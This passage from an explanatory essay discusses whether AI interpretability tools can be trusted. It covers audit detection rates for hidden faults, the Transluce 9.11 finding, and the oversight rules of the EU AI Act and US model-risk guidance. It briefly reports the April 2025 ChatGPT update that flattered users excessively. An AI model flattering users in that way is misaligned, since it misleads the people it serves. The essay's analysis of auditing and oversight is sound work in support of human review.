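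Companies that sell interpretability tools are optimistic too. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points to the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became clear only when users complained. Goodfire says that these tests, which looked only at the model's behaviour, gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that an interpretability tool would have caught the problem, and Goodfire has an interest in suggesting that it would.

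If Anyone Builds It gives the most pessimistic estimate, guessing that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be to tackle the largest problems in AI. The range is so wide that it mostly expresses an attitude. But its writers say they are fans of the research, and they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. The book also quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

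One of their examples shows how a real success could mislead an executive. In late 2024, researchers at the independent lab Transluce studied why a small Llama model ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Some of its most active internal units had labels connected with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model answered correctly.

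Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the website, applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of units relate to is different from fully understanding even one. A manager who heard only that researchers had found and removed a mistaken thought could easily conclude that they can do this for any fault. But the researchers started with a known error, and a release decision depends largely on faults that nobody has found yet.

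### What a clean report is worth

An executive is probably most tempted to trust the statement "we looked inside the model and found nothing wrong". How much it should reassure her depends on how often the method detects real faults. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 have a hidden fault, and an audit wrongly flags 10% of the 80 sound ones.

| | Audit finds 60% of faults | Audit finds 20% of faults |
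|---|---|---|
| Faulty models with a clean report | 8 | 16 |
| Sound models with a clean report | 72 | 72 |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is faulty | 8/80 = 10% | 16/88 = 18% |
| Chance that a model with an alarm is faulty | 12/20 = 60% | 4/12 = 33% |

Before the audit, the chance of a fault was 20%. A clean report from the better audit halves that chance, while a clean report from the worse audit hardly changes it, even if the two reports are worded identically.

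An alarm from either audit raises the chance of a fault well above 20%, which is enough to justify more tests before release. A team can therefore reasonably delay a launch because of an alarm from an unreliable tool, but it should count a clean result toward approval only if the tool's detection rate is known to be high. Researchers can roughly estimate that rate by planting faults, as in the auditing games. The estimate is rough because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

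An executive who doesn't understand sparse autoencoders can still ask how often the same team, with the same tools, has found faults that someone else had hidden. If nobody knows, a report of no faults shouldn't change her mind much.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets some rules on this for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems.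 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

The best-known approach for banks in the United States is the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are independent of a model's developers, know enough to find its weaknesses, and have the standing to get them fixed. The agencies also asked banks to check that their data were suitable and to compare a model's predictions with later outcomes.

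The bank's slide is a useful test of both.

| What went wrong | Articles 13 and 14 | The 2011 US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filled in missing job records with the average | Unlikely to catch it, though other parts of the Act deal with data quality | Likely to catch it, if reviewers examine the data |
| The ranking changes when the analyst retrains the model | Might catch it, if the provider discloses it or an overseer asks | Might catch it, if reviewers test the explanation as well as the model |
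| The slide extends a result about app applicants to everyone | Unlikely to catch it | Might catch it, if reviewers read what executives receive |
| The executive takes the scores as causes and plans a campaign | Unlikely to catch it | Unlikely to catch it, because the campaign doesn't use the model |

Article 14 covers over-reliance on a system's output, such as a credit score, but not on explanations of that output. A lending officer could be properly sceptical of every score and still believe a false account of why the model produces them. The article also protects the decisions of the person who oversees the system day to day, who may not be the executive who approved it or who uses a finding about it for some other purpose.

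Effective challenge is the stronger safeguard, because it puts a reviewer who can run the tool herself between the practitioner and the decision-maker. But the 2011 guidance did not single out explanation tools for testing, and reviewers may trust SHAP for the same poor reasons as everyone else. Confirming that the team ran SHAP only checks the procedure. To challenge the explanation, a reviewer would have to try to make it fail, as in the test with lower debt ratios.

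People affected by a decision can sometimes expose a bad explanation from outside. Evite and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law lets people contest certain automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. An applicant whom the bank rejected for "too much debt" could pay some off and apply again. A second rejection would be good evidence that the explanation was a poor guide to what she should do, but the bank would learn this only if someone connected her complaint to the slide.

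Rules that only require an explanation could make over-reliance worse, because every decision-maker would then have something reassuring to read. When Nahar and colleagues graded students on following a detailed policy, compliance rose but the explanations remained hard to understand. A more useful rule would require someone independent of the team to take the sentence the decision-maker receives, work out what the model should do if the sentence were true, and check whether the model does it.
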